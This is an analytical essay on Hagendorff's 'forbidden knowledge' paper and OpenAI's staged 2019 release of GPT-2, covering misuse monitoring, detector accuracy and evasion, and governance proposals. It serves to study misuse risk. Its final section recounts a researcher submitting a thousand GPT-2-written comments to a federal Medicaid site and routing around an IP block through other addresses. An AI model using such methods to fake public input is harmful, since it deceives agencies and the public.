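# Hagendorff's "Forbidden Knowledge in Machine Learning" and the Staged Release of GPT-2

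## How OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019

Thilo Hagendorff's *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* is a paper on whether researchers should withhold some machine learning results. Hagendorff, then at the University of Tübingen, posted it as a preprint in November 2019. The journal *AI & Society* published it online in August 2020 and in volume 36 in 2021. One of its examples is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four stages between February and November 2019.

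### The model

GPT-2 is a language model: a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts the next word. The program then adds that word to the text and predicts again, for as long as the user likes, and in this way a predictor becomes a writer. In symbols, a language model gives a text of n words the probability

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. Training means adjusting the model, over and over, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that people actually wrote. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, the company trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages. To avoid the worst of the web, it took only pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three "karma",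 Reddit's points for approval.

Training adjusts a set of numbers, 1.5 billion of them in the largest GPT-2. Researchers call these numbers parameters when counting them and weights when referring to their values after training. The parameter count measures the model's size, while the weights are, for practical purposes, the model itself. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without asking the developer, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts so that it produces more text like them. OpenAI had done this with Amazon reviews, producing a model that wrote reviews for a chosen star rating.

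Dual-use research and tools can serve both good and harmful ends. A review generator is a fair example, since it can help a customer write an honest review or help a seller write fake reviews from many invented customers.

OpenAI described samples of GPT-2's writing as coherent for a page or more, but it had picked them by hand and admitted that a good one usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself or wrote about fires burning under water. It also did fairly well at tasks for which it had no specific training. It scored 70.7 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7 per cent, and people score above 92 per cent.

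### The decision of February 2019

OpenAI expected models of this kind to lead to writing assistants, more capable dialogue programs, and better translation and speech recognition. It also listed four possible malicious uses: producing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People were already doing all of these things, but OpenAI worried that the new techniques were "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". The company did not point to anyone who had used GPT-2 in these ways.

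OpenAI withheld the training dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model. It published a technical paper, a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth the size, and the code for producing text with it. Anyone who wanted the full model would have to collect a comparable dataset, write the training code and pay for the computing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could do this. It claimed only that withholding would limit how many organisations could do so at first, and would give the field more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a later survey of the field, likewise describes the limited release as an attempt to gain time, so that OpenAI could test for bias and prepare for misuse while society got used to large language models.

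OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Nearly a year earlier, it had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. It now pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long argued over what to publish, and hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a case study for AI. OpenAI was trying both to limit a possible harm and to set a precedent, and the decision could achieve one without the other.

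### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI had announced no plan to release the larger models; it promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. It adopted "staged release" as its stated policy in May, in an update to the original announcement, and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with pauses in which people could assess the models and the effects of each release. By November OpenAI was writing of "our original staged release plan", which is accurate if it refers to the plan made in May. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a later overview of release methods, treats all nine months as one staged release in four sizes. That is a fair description of what happened, though OpenAI settled on the method only at the second step.

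| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's earlier figure | What else came out with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | A report on the release, a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
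| November | 1.5 billion | None | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The third column is there because the parameter counts cause confusion. OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million. It was using the corrected counts by August, but the old labels still appear in other people's papers, so "345M" and "355M" refer to the same GPT-2 model.

In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model. It judged this model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the largest, and it believed that many others could already train something similar. It also considered how easily people of varying skill could get coherent text out of each size, and how much demand there was for good uses. At the same time, it began sharing the two larger models privately with partners in AI and security research.

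*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which OpenAI issued in August 2019 and revised in November, presents the intervals between releases as time for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. The intervals are more than a delay only if something learned in one can stop the next release. OpenAI allowed for this in August, when it planned to publish the largest model within a few months but wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change the plan. It did not say how bad the findings or the misuse would have to be.

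OpenAI went ahead with the last stage of the GPT-2 release in November 2019, by which time other developers had released larger language models. It said it finished the sequence so that the field would have one complete staged release to learn from.

### What the research partners found

In August OpenAI named four research partners that were studying both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased one. Cornell University was studying how readily people fall for disinformation written by language models. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was exploring how terrorists and extremists could use GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Oregon were building tests for bias in the model's output. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model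 on specialised documents, and whether a detector built for one language model would work on another. When OpenAI announced the final release, it reported results only from Cornell and Middlebury, and relied on its own tests for its findings on bias and detection.

The Cornell research mattered most. The full version, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* by Kreps, McCain and Brundage, came out in 2020, a year after the last release. The political scientist Sarah Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds, but OpenAI provided early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and Miles Brundage worked for OpenAI. The evidence on whether to release the model was therefore not fully independent of OpenAI.

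In the first of the study's three experiments, the researchers gave GPT-2 the opening sentence or two of a *New York Times* story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had the model write the rest. They then discarded the least convincing results. The study's methods *Appendix* (2020) says they looked for bad grammar, wrong facts about named people and drift into other subjects, such as a text that moved from Kim Jong Un to Easter cake. This was meant to imitate a propagandist with decent English and some spare time. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had found such text credible, compared with 83 per cent for the real article, and wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. It released the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement.

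When a person chooses the best samples, it is hard to tell how much of the credibility comes from the model, so the third experiment removed that step. The researchers and OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger models and used a short program to remove advertising lines and unfinished final sentences. The program never dropped a whole story. On 16 and 17 October 2019 they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit 203 readers for the 355-million model, 199 for the 774-million model and 207 for the largest. Each reader saw a different story and rated its credibility on a four-step scale, then answered similar questions about whether it was believable, accurate and clear.

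OpenAI gave the results as scores out of ten. The 355-million model got 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. The company wrote that this made it more inclined to release the largest model, even though that model had scored highest. Anyone could already download the 774-million model, so what mattered was how much more convincing the largest model would make a forger's text. It raised the score by 0.19 points, compared with the 0.65-point rise from the 355-million to the 774-million model.

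A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test supports the comparison. It finds the largest gap, D, between two models in the share of ratings at or below any given score. For the two largest models, the *Appendix* gives a D of 0.05 and a p-value of 0.96, which means that if readers found both models equally credible, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 96 times in 100. Between the 355-million- and 774-million-parameter models, D was 0.61, with a p-value that rounds to zero. That D is surprisingly large for two averages only 0.65 points apart, so the finding that the models differed is more trustworthy than the exact figure. In the experiment with hand-picked stories, Kreps and colleagues likewise report that readers found the medium and large models' versions about as credible as the *Times* original, and the version from the smallest of the three much less credible.

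OpenAI could learn only so much from the October survey. A small final increase is little evidence that the total increase was safe, and a developer who looks only at the latest increase could approve a long series of small ones. The big increase here came between the May and August models, and it was measured in the survey only after both were public. The readers were also unrepresentative. Around six in ten had a college degree, about twice the share among American adults, and college graduates were less credulous in another of the experiments. The general public might have rated all three models higher, though it is less clear that this would have changed the differences between them.

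The second experiment tested whether believing a story also changes readers' minds. It used articles on immigration from the *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press and Fox News, alongside GPT-2's versions. Readers tended to trust whichever original suited their politics, but none of the articles shifted their views on immigration. Kreps and colleagues concluded that an article can sound credible without persuading readers, at least on the topics they had studied. This is reassuring about a single article, but less relevant to spam or impersonation, where the sender only needs to be believed briefly.

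Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each. They also found that automatic detectors, though not very accurate on this material, could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that a machine had written it. Because the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, the study showed that extremists could do this, but not whether any had tried. In its November announcement, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

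Still, this kind of fine-tuning requires the weights, which OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI could have replied that three smaller sets of weights were already public and that a determined group could fine-tune one of those, but it did not make that argument. It explained how the Cornell scores affected its decision, but reported the Middlebury finding without explaining what role, if any, that finding had played.

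## What Hagendorff means by forbidden knowledge and how he would govern it

Hagendorff defines forbidden knowledge as knowledge "considered too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to be produced or shared". The idea comes from the tree of knowledge in the Bible, and in modern times it has mattered mostly in weapons research, computer security and a few other fields. One of his examples is a 2002 paper on synthesizing poliovirus, which raised fears of bioterrorism. He also applies the term to GPT-2 and other machine learning applications, including software that turns ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes, a program that wins at poker, and a Facebook tool that looks for signs of suicidal intent.

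### The definition and its neighbours

Hagendorff names three grounds for forbidding knowledge. The first is its nature, which matters mainly in religion. The second is how it is obtained, such as through an unethical experiment on human beings. The third is the consequences of making it public, and his paper deals only with these. *The production of forbidden knowledge*, a study of how the idea fits into research on ignorance, reports that the literature usually recognises just two types, one based on methods and one on consequences. Because Hagendorff sets methods aside, his paper doesn't cover the complaint that researchers trained a model on personal data without permission, which applies even if the finished model harms nobody.

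He also requires that machine learning be essential to the knowledge and that the techniques already exist, though the journal version makes an exception for a short paragraph on artificial general intelligence. The term still covers both a system's output, such as a guess about a stranger's sexual orientation, and the methods for building the system. GPT-2 belongs with the methods, because the danger might lie in knowing how to produce millions of paragraphs and hardly lies in any single one.

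Hagendorff says his concept is similar to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "information hazard." In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses that term for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Calling knowledge forbidden goes beyond identifying such a risk to judging what people should do. A medical textbook that lists fatal doses poses an information hazard, but almost nobody thinks publishers should withhold it. Anyone who wants to prohibit information has to show that the risk is serious enough to justify the loss from withholding it.

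*Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's subtypes. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without the details. In an attention hazard, the harm comes from drawing attention to something already known. GPT-2's weights are closest to a data hazard, though they are more like a tool than a fact. Withholding them did not keep people from learning that a large enough language model can write passable news, because OpenAI had announced it.

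Dual use is a wider category than forbidden knowledge. Hagendorff regards most machine learning as dual-use or general-purpose technology, so he thinks restricting basic research in the field would be a mistake. He also stresses that a tool's users may have different aims from its builders. Well-meaning researchers can therefore produce forbidden knowledge, and their good intentions do not settle whether they should publish it.

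### Does society make knowledge forbidden?

According to Hagendorff, nobody can determine for all times and cultures which knowledge should be forbidden. The decision to withhold knowledge depends on the social environment, "not the knowledge itself". He concludes that the reason for limits is the current political and cultural climate, and that machine learning as a science is not dangerous.

One of Hagendorff's examples is a 2018 study in which Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang reported that a neural network was better than people at detecting sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Police in a country that punishes homosexuality could use such a classifier to choose suspects, while in a society where nobody cared about the answer it would be intrusive but not very dangerous. Kosinski and Wang hoped for a future of tolerant, well-educated people, a hope that Hagendorff says may sound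 naïve given current political trends.

But the same case shows how hard the claim is to apply. A published paper reaches both tolerant and intolerant countries, so researchers would have to decide with the least tolerant ones in mind. Facebook could keep its suicide-prevention tool out of Europe because it ran the tool itself, but researchers can't keep a published paper out of particular countries.

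The poker program, Pluribus, is a harder case for Hagendorff. It beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em, and in 2019 its developers published only pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run, because they judged that the risk of releasing the full code outweighed the benefits. Political climate has little effect on that risk, since people would cheat at online poker under almost any government. The harm still depends on the social fact that people play poker for money, but in this sense the harm from any knowledge depends on how people live, and the claim no longer tells us much. The knowledge matters too, since a program that played poker badly would threaten nobody in the same society. More accurately, the harm depends on both what the knowledge enables and who is likely to use it.

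### The argument in steps

Hagendorff does not number his premises, but the general argument of the paper runs roughly as follows:

1. There will always be people and organisations with malign motives who exploit whatever technology allows.
2. The more detail researchers share, the less skill such people need.
3. Digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can reliably control them once they spread.
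4. Therefore researchers should share some results only in part, late or not at all.

The first premise, that malign actors exist, is hard to deny, but it is true of every technology, so we cannot use it to decide which results to withhold. In the preprint, Hagendorff calls it "a fundamental premise of the paper" and says that this constant has to guide the handling of forbidden knowledge. In the journal version, he replaces both statements and writes that the mere possibility of someone doing harm somewhere "cannot be the main reason for restricting scientific knowledge excessively". He wants people to study the likely offenders, the skills they need, the size of the harm and the ease of access. He also notes that a lone individual lacks the means and reach of a large platform, though platforms face more public scrutiny. This shift to assessing the risk case by case is the most important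 change between the two versions.

The second premise holds best for amateurs. Hagendorff argues that talent is scarce, so abuse becomes less likely when a technique is hard to reproduce. But a state-backed group can hire the talent, and missing details will only slow it down. Other suppliers are also a problem, and Hagendorff lists several services that were already offering the public what more cautious developers held back. One was Grover, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence let people use to create fake news on any topic. More generally, ready-made software and manuals steadily reduce what a user has to know, a trend he calls "deskilling." This is a reason to worry, as he says, but it also weakens the case for restraint by any single developer. He answers partly that restraint can spread by example and partly that society has to prepare for the technology anyway.

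As evidence for the third premise, he could point to DeepNude, the program that produced the fake nudes. Its developers stopped selling it shortly after release, but people could still use it on various websites. One objection is that if information escapes this easily, withheld results will escape too. Hagendorff largely agrees. He describes the mechanisms for controlling forbidden knowledge as unreliable in many cases, and recommends combining restrictions with public education and, for some topics, not doing the research at all. One could also reply, though he does not spell this out, that a researcher can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one, which favours some delay even when secrecy will not last.

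Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that, for some results, the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost. The benefits can be large. Kosinski and Wang defended publication by arguing that silence would deprive people of the chance to protect themselves and lawmakers of the chance to act. In the case of intelligence agencies, Hagendorff similarly thinks that openness about forbidden knowledge may be an ethical duty, since society can respond only to threats it knows about. In the journal version, he also lists the advantages of open access, including replication, auditing and less duplicated work. He concedes that weighing them against the risks can be difficult, but does not say how to do it.

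In the journal version, Hagendorff also considers whether his argument applies to the paper itself, since it broadly surveys technologies open to misuse. He accepts the objection as reasonable, but replies that loose inspiration without practical instructions does only weak harm, and that the value of starting the debate outweighs that harm. Here he weighs a benefit against a harm, which he does not do in his general argument.

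### Forbidding publication or forbidding research

Rosa Senent and Diego Bueso took up the concept three years after the preprint, in *The Banality of (Automated) Evil* (2022). They borrow Hannah Arendt's idea that people do evil by failing to think, and apply it to three cases: deepfake pornography, the Kosinski and Wang study, and the use of personal data to influence elections. They agree that machine learning needs the concept of forbidden knowledge but prefer the term "dangerous knowledge." Their term has the advantage of leaving open what should be done about the danger, which brings it closer to Bostrom's hazard.

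They disagree with Hagendorff mainly about what to forbid. Following the philosopher Deborah Johnson, they hold that science should serve the good of humanity, and that this can mean ruling out whole lines of inquiry. They think researchers should not try to expose people's sexual orientation at all. Hagendorff concludes instead that the limits should fall on sharing insights and that legitimate research should stay free. But he is not consistent about this, since elsewhere he calls it an ethical requirement to refrain from "conducting research or publishing it in certain areas", because some dangers have no equivalent of a software patch. He also allows that narrow strands of applied research, in synthetic media for example, could be restricted, though this would somewhat limit scientific freedom. By this reasoning GPT-2 is a poor candidate for a research ban, because the same kind of model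 can be used for translation as well as propaganda, so only limits on sharing remain.

Senent and Bueso also question whether the face study produced much knowledge. Its photographs showed only white people in the United States, it left out bisexuals, and the differences it reported included make-up, facial hair and baseball caps. A network that picks up on such differences has learned how some people present themselves, which does not show that facial structure reveals sexuality. Hagendorff himself became more cautious about the findings. In the preprint, he says that a replication confirmed them; in the journal version, he says that it confirmed some of them, and he leaves open how far the predictions depend on biology or on grooming and lifestyle. He adds that the study may at least create the expectation that a face reveals sexual orientation. That expectation would be enough to do harm,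 because an official who trusts a bad classifier can use it to persecute people. This concern extends beyond Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information.

Senent and Bueso say a machine learning algorithm needs processed data and code, so they propose restricting access to large social datasets and offering identified users a demonstration in place of the full code. They cite Hagendorff for the claim that OpenAI did this with GPT-3, though his example was its predecessor, GPT-2. Their scheme has a serious gap because it leaves out trained weights, and anyone who has those doesn't need the training data. Their comparison with the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme is weak for a related reason, because anyone can copy a file, but the enriched uranium that the agreement limited is hard to produce.

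### Applying the assessment tables to GPT-2

Hagendorff offers two tables for judging a result. The first, adapted from decision frameworks for dual-use technology in other fields, has five dimensions, each with a description of "low" and "high". He does not rate GPT-2 on them. Applying the preprint's descriptions to the full model of February 2019, when OpenAI was withholding its weights, gives something like this:

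| Dimension | What "high" means in the preprint | The 1.5-billion-parameter model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | Whole societies suffer, with major damage or high costs | Disinformation could affect a society; spam and impersonation mostly hurt individuals | Uncertain, possibly high |
| Imminence of harm | Someone has the knowledge already or could soon have it | OpenAI had the model and knew that some other researchers could build one | High |
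| Ease of access | A closed organisation controls the knowledge, or the hardware and data are hard to get | OpenAI held the weights, but the model's existence was public and computing power was for sale | Partly low, partly high |
| Skills needed | Only highly skilled people can gain the knowledge | Building the model took experts; running a finished copy would take much less | High before release, lower after |
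| Awareness | People can easily see the knowledge emerge or see its misuse | OpenAI announced the model, but covert misuse would be hard to see | High for the model, low for misuse |

The third row appears to be reversed. Knowledge that a closed organisation controls is the hardest for an outsider to get, yet the preprint describes this as high ease of access. "Difficulty of access" would fit the descriptions better. Even with that correction, a reader could not add up the ratings, because "high" is a bad sign for magnitude and imminence but mostly a good sign for skills and awareness.

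The larger problem is what to do with the ratings once one has them. Hagendorff gives the dimensions no weights and sets no threshold for withholding a result. Two reviewers could agree on every cell above and still disagree about whether to release GPT-2. He suggests further questions, such as how likely the harm is, how long it would last and whether anyone could trace or redress it, but does not say how the answers should count. Nor does either table score benefits. A complete rule would recommend release only if

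B > (p₁ − p₀) × H,

where B is the benefit of release, H is the size of the harm, p₁ is the probability of that harm if the developer releases the result, and p₀ is its probability if the developer does not. The five dimensions help with H and say something about the two probabilities, but nothing about B. The formula is crude, since it treats harm as a single event, but it shows which estimates a reviewer would still have to supply.

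Hagendorff seems to have grown more modest about this between versions. In the preprint's abstract he promises "norms" for deciding whether and when to prevent the spread of information, while in the journal's abstract he offers "deliberations" and a "tentative ethical framework", though the journal version's introduction still gives the goal as outlining norms. The later abstract is more accurate, because the tables work as a checklist. A research group that had never considered misuse would learn something from filling them in.

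His second table ranks what researchers can share in eight grades, from least to most available: a mere idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. In February 2019 the full GPT-2 was at about the fourth grade, a detailed paper. But the code for producing text was public (grade seven), and so was the small model (grade six), even though its training data (grade five) stayed private.

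So the order of the grades is open to question. GPT-2's weights, for example, were more useful to a forger than the training code would have been, since someone with only the code would still have had to train the model.

The grades also fit staged release poorly, because they rank the kind of thing a developer shares, while OpenAI mainly varied the size of the model. The weights it released in February and November both count as "trained models", although the November model was far larger. Hagendorff lists other factors that affect availability, such as cost, comments in the code and details of the hardware, but not the size or ability of the model. He mentions staged release in the text as one way of sharing by degrees, but does not include it in his table.

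### How he would govern forbidden knowledge

The proposed measures include laws and export controls, voluntary guidelines and codes of conduct, and technical restrictions. A table in the preprint pairs each measure with a possible side effect. For example, mandatory reporting may drive research into secrecy, and codes of conduct may be adopted for show to deflect criticism. Hagendorff recommends combining measures and does not single one out as the best.

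One place to intervene is peer review. Authors would have to discuss the foreseeable effects of their work, good and bad, and ways to reduce the bad ones. Reviewers could reject a paper whose effects were mainly negative, and editors could ask for staged or delayed publication. Hagendorff sees two weaknesses: companies have no such review process, and researchers can post their work on preprint servers without review. The proposal would not have covered OpenAI, which released GPT-2 itself. According to the preprint's table, authors also have a motive to play down the risks of work they want to publish.

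For results that are too risky to publish but useful to other researchers, he proposes sharing among trusted parties, modelled on how computer security firms exchange threat information. The sender would first check that the recipient was trustworthy, agree on the purpose and scope, remove sensitive details where necessary and consider the possible consequences. The strictest form restricts the information to a single meeting. The least strict lets a fixed group of partner organisations have it, and OpenAI's arrangement with its research partners in 2019 was close to this. The main risk is that a partner abuses the trust.

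Under central access licensing, approved users would run a model remotely while its owner stored the code and model securely. The owner could limit how often or how fast they used it and prohibit particular uses in the terms of service. Hagendorff claims only that this would make misuse less likely. It is still his best answer to the third premise, because an owner who has never handed over the weights can cut off a user. The drawback, according to the preprint, is that power becomes concentrated in a few organisations.

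His most ambitious proposal is a state AI agency, comparable to the authorities for nuclear energy or the environment. It would monitor new technology, keep certain information classified and educate the public about the dangers, partly by promoting tolerance and equal rights. He includes tolerance because he thinks the social climate makes knowledge dangerous. But an agency that can classify research would itself hold forbidden knowledge. Hagendorff wants elected representatives to oversee what intelligence agencies know, but he does not say who would oversee this agency. Until it exists, he would divide the work among research teams, the administrators of their institutions, journal editors and independent committees. For GPT-2 in 2019, the research team and the administrators were both inside OpenAI, and no journal editor or independent committee had the power to stop a release.

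## What the paper says about GPT-2, and whether its doubt was justified

Hagendorff names GPT-2 in only two places. His introduction lists it, next to the Kosinski and Wang study, as an example of "high-stakes machine learning research", and a later part on synthetic media discusses it in one six-sentence paragraph. A few other remarks are relevant to the model but don't name it, such as one that companies like OpenAI do not publish the full-size versions of hazardous applications. The introduction also quotes three OpenAI documents to show that researchers themselves want rules for publication.

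The longer paragraph begins by claiming that both researching synthetic media and publishing that research are delicate. Hagendorff writes that OpenAI's researchers had shown this by building a text generator so powerful that they chose a staged release. He mentions the partner universities, and OpenAI's fear that GPT-2 would make disinformation campaigns cheaper and spambots easier to build. Only the last sentence is critical of OpenAI. The company had reported "minimal evidence of misuse", and he doubts that its monitoring was reliable. The monitoring focused mainly on online communities, so it could mostly detect current, public plans or cases, but not private plans, future misuse or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups, often backed by a state, that run long-term covert operations.

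Hagendorff gives no overall verdict on the release, though a reader can infer mild approval. In the preprint's table of publication paths, he places staged publication between no publication and full publication. Right after his paragraph on GPT-2, he finds it "astounding" how unquestioningly researchers had published advances in fake video, so he presumably prefers OpenAI's approach to that. But he does not say whether nine months was long enough, or whether OpenAI should have released the largest model at all.

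The two versions of the paper also differ in what they report about the release. The preprint lists the four model sizes and the month each was released, ending with the full model in November 2019. The journal version drops this list and the reference to OpenAI's announcement of the last release. It still contains the phrase "original decision" about withholding the model, which hints at a later decision, but it does not state that the full model came out. Someone reading it in August 2020, nine months after the release, could reasonably have thought that OpenAI was still withholding the model.

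### How OpenAI watched for misuse

The phrase "minimal evidence of misuse" comes from the August 2019 version of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In it, OpenAI said it monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It also consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence, and drew on proofs of concept, which are small demonstrations that a particular misuse would work. It refused to describe the exact process because malicious groups would abandon any source they knew it was watching. That reason is sensible, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to judge how much misuse the monitoring would have caught.

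OpenAI sorted the people it worried about into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of people with little skill or money, some ideologically motivated and some just curious. OpenAI's example of the harm they can do was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to post offensive tweets. The middle tier consists of people who can program moderately well and are willing to build a harmful product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats.

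The lower two tiers often organise in public, so OpenAI could watch them. It saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage of the February announcement. This talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit public plans for misuse, but no large-scale misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. Programmers had built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and the chat service Discord. OpenAI saw a high potential for abuse in these because malicious groups organise on such sites, but it judged that turning them into a fully working malicious tool would be slow.

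OpenAI thought the top tier was the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. It wrote that the actions of such groups are "notoriously difficult to monitor and mitigate", and that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them. It thought governments and specialist companies were better equipped for that. It added, without giving details, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

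So Hagendorff's objection is largely OpenAI's own caveat. He uses the same term for the groups that OpenAI could not see, but he does not tell his readers that OpenAI made the point first. He does draw a stronger conclusion, taking OpenAI's inability to see these groups as a reason to doubt the finding, which OpenAI considered limited but still useful.

He has a point, because OpenAI counted the minimal evidence of misuse among its reasons for confidence in publishing the 774-million-parameter model. It is hard to find that lack of evidence reassuring while also saying that the most dangerous group is the one nobody can observe. His complaint about future misuse is weaker, because monitoring cannot detect what has not happened yet, and OpenAI had proofs of concept, including Middlebury's synthetic propaganda, to explore what future misuse might look like.

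He also leaves out a good deal. He does not mention the talks with security experts and intelligence policymakers, which were the part of the effort most likely to find covert groups, or the governments' experiments, which would have helped his case. In August the public had only the two smallest models, and the larger of those for just three months, so the finding was weak evidence of how people would use the bigger ones. Most importantly, he does not say what OpenAI should have done instead. If nobody outside an intelligence service can observe a state-backed group, waiting longer for evidence would not have helped, and OpenAI would have had to decide on other grounds.

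### What it is worth to find nothing

A small calculation shows how far the monitoring should have reassured anyone. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters. Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent estimate that covert misuse is going on, and that the monitoring would catch such misuse with probability d. If it never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing changes the estimate to

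P(misuse | nothing found) = 0.3 × (1 − d) / (0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7).

If the monitoring would catch only a tenth of cases, the result is 0.27 / 0.97, or about 28 per cent, so we have learned almost nothing from the search. If it would catch four fifths, the result is 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 per cent.

OpenAI's search was probably nearer the second figure for amateurs who discuss their plans on forums, and nearer the first for an intelligence service. Finding no misuse is therefore fair evidence about amateurs but very poor evidence about intelligence services, where Hagendorff's doubt is justified. Even a worthless search, though, leaves the estimate at 30 per cent rather than raising it. His argument removes a reason for thinking that GPT-2 was harmless, but gives no reason to think that somebody misused it. Anyone who believes that somebody did needs another basis for the 30 per cent, such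 as an estimate of how much money the model would save a propagandist who already employs writers.

### The detector

OpenAI would have depended less on what people said in forums if it could have searched the web for GPT-2's writing. It did build a detector, released with the largest model in November, by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the detector was right about 95 per cent of the time on text from the largest model, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A much simpler detector from May, which looked only at single words and pairs of words, was right 88 per cent of the time on the smallest model and 74 per cent on the largest when GPT-2's word choice was unrestricted. The new detector was less accurate on short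 texts, and passed 90 per cent only at about 70 words.

OpenAI got the 95 per cent figure by testing the detector on 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts, a mixture that no ordinary website has. If a site receives 10,000 posts, 1 per cent of them synthetic, and the detector is right about 95 per cent of both kinds, it will flag 95 of the 100 synthetic posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only about 16 per cent of the 590 flagged posts would be synthetic, so a moderator who deleted them all would mostly be deleting posts written by people.

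With 99.9 per cent accuracy, the share would rise to about 91 per cent. This is roughly why OpenAI wrote in August that a working system would probably need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accurate. In November, OpenAI accepted that its detector was not good enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as the number of accounts that share an internet address.

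The rate of false alarms matters most in this calculation. The Middlebury researchers could make some use of a detector that missed most of their synthetic propaganda, because it rarely flagged human writing. Forgers can also adapt. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its other detection methods fell from 83–85 per cent to 76 per cent. OpenAI admitted that publishing the new detector also gave forgers something to test their text against.

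### A thousand comments about Medicaid

Most of the GPT-2 uses that OpenAI knew about in 2019 were benign, such as completing code, correcting grammar and writing poetry. One was Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type an opening and have GPT-2 continue it. Hagendorff lists it among the platforms that offer the public what institutions such as OpenAI hold back. This is misleading, because the site launched with models that OpenAI itself had released.

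A more serious use came in the last week of October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the largest model. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, describes flooding a US government website with machine-written comments. The agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, was inviting comments on Idaho's plan to attach work requirements to the state's Medicaid programme. Federal agencies must consider the relevant comments they receive.

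Weiss used the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, which had been public since February. He collected 18,896 comments people had submitted on similar plans in 17 states, replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's, and fine-tuned the model on the result. It produced 179,034 comments, of which he read 2,082 and kept the 1,001 that seemed most coherent and relevant. Between 26 and 30 October a program submitted them one by one, with random pauses. After 897 comments the site stopped accepting connections from his IP address, so he sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 the agency received.

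He then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell the two kinds apart. The 108 who passed a preliminary test on obvious examples each judged 20 comments and were right 49.63 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. They recognised only 31 per cent of the machine's comments, against 67 per cent of the human ones, so they tended to assume that a person had written the comments. Weiss had thrown out about half of the comments he looked at, so this result is for GPT-2 with a human editor. But the editing was quick, and he estimated that such an operation, without the survey, would cost less than 100 dollars.

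Whether this counts as misuse depends partly on the definition. On 4 November, the first working day after the comment period, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them, so they did not influence its decision. Otherwise, he had done on a real government site very nearly what OpenAI feared in February, when it warned of automated abuse and faked posts. OpenAI did not mention the case in its announcement that November and wrote that it had seen no instances of misuse.

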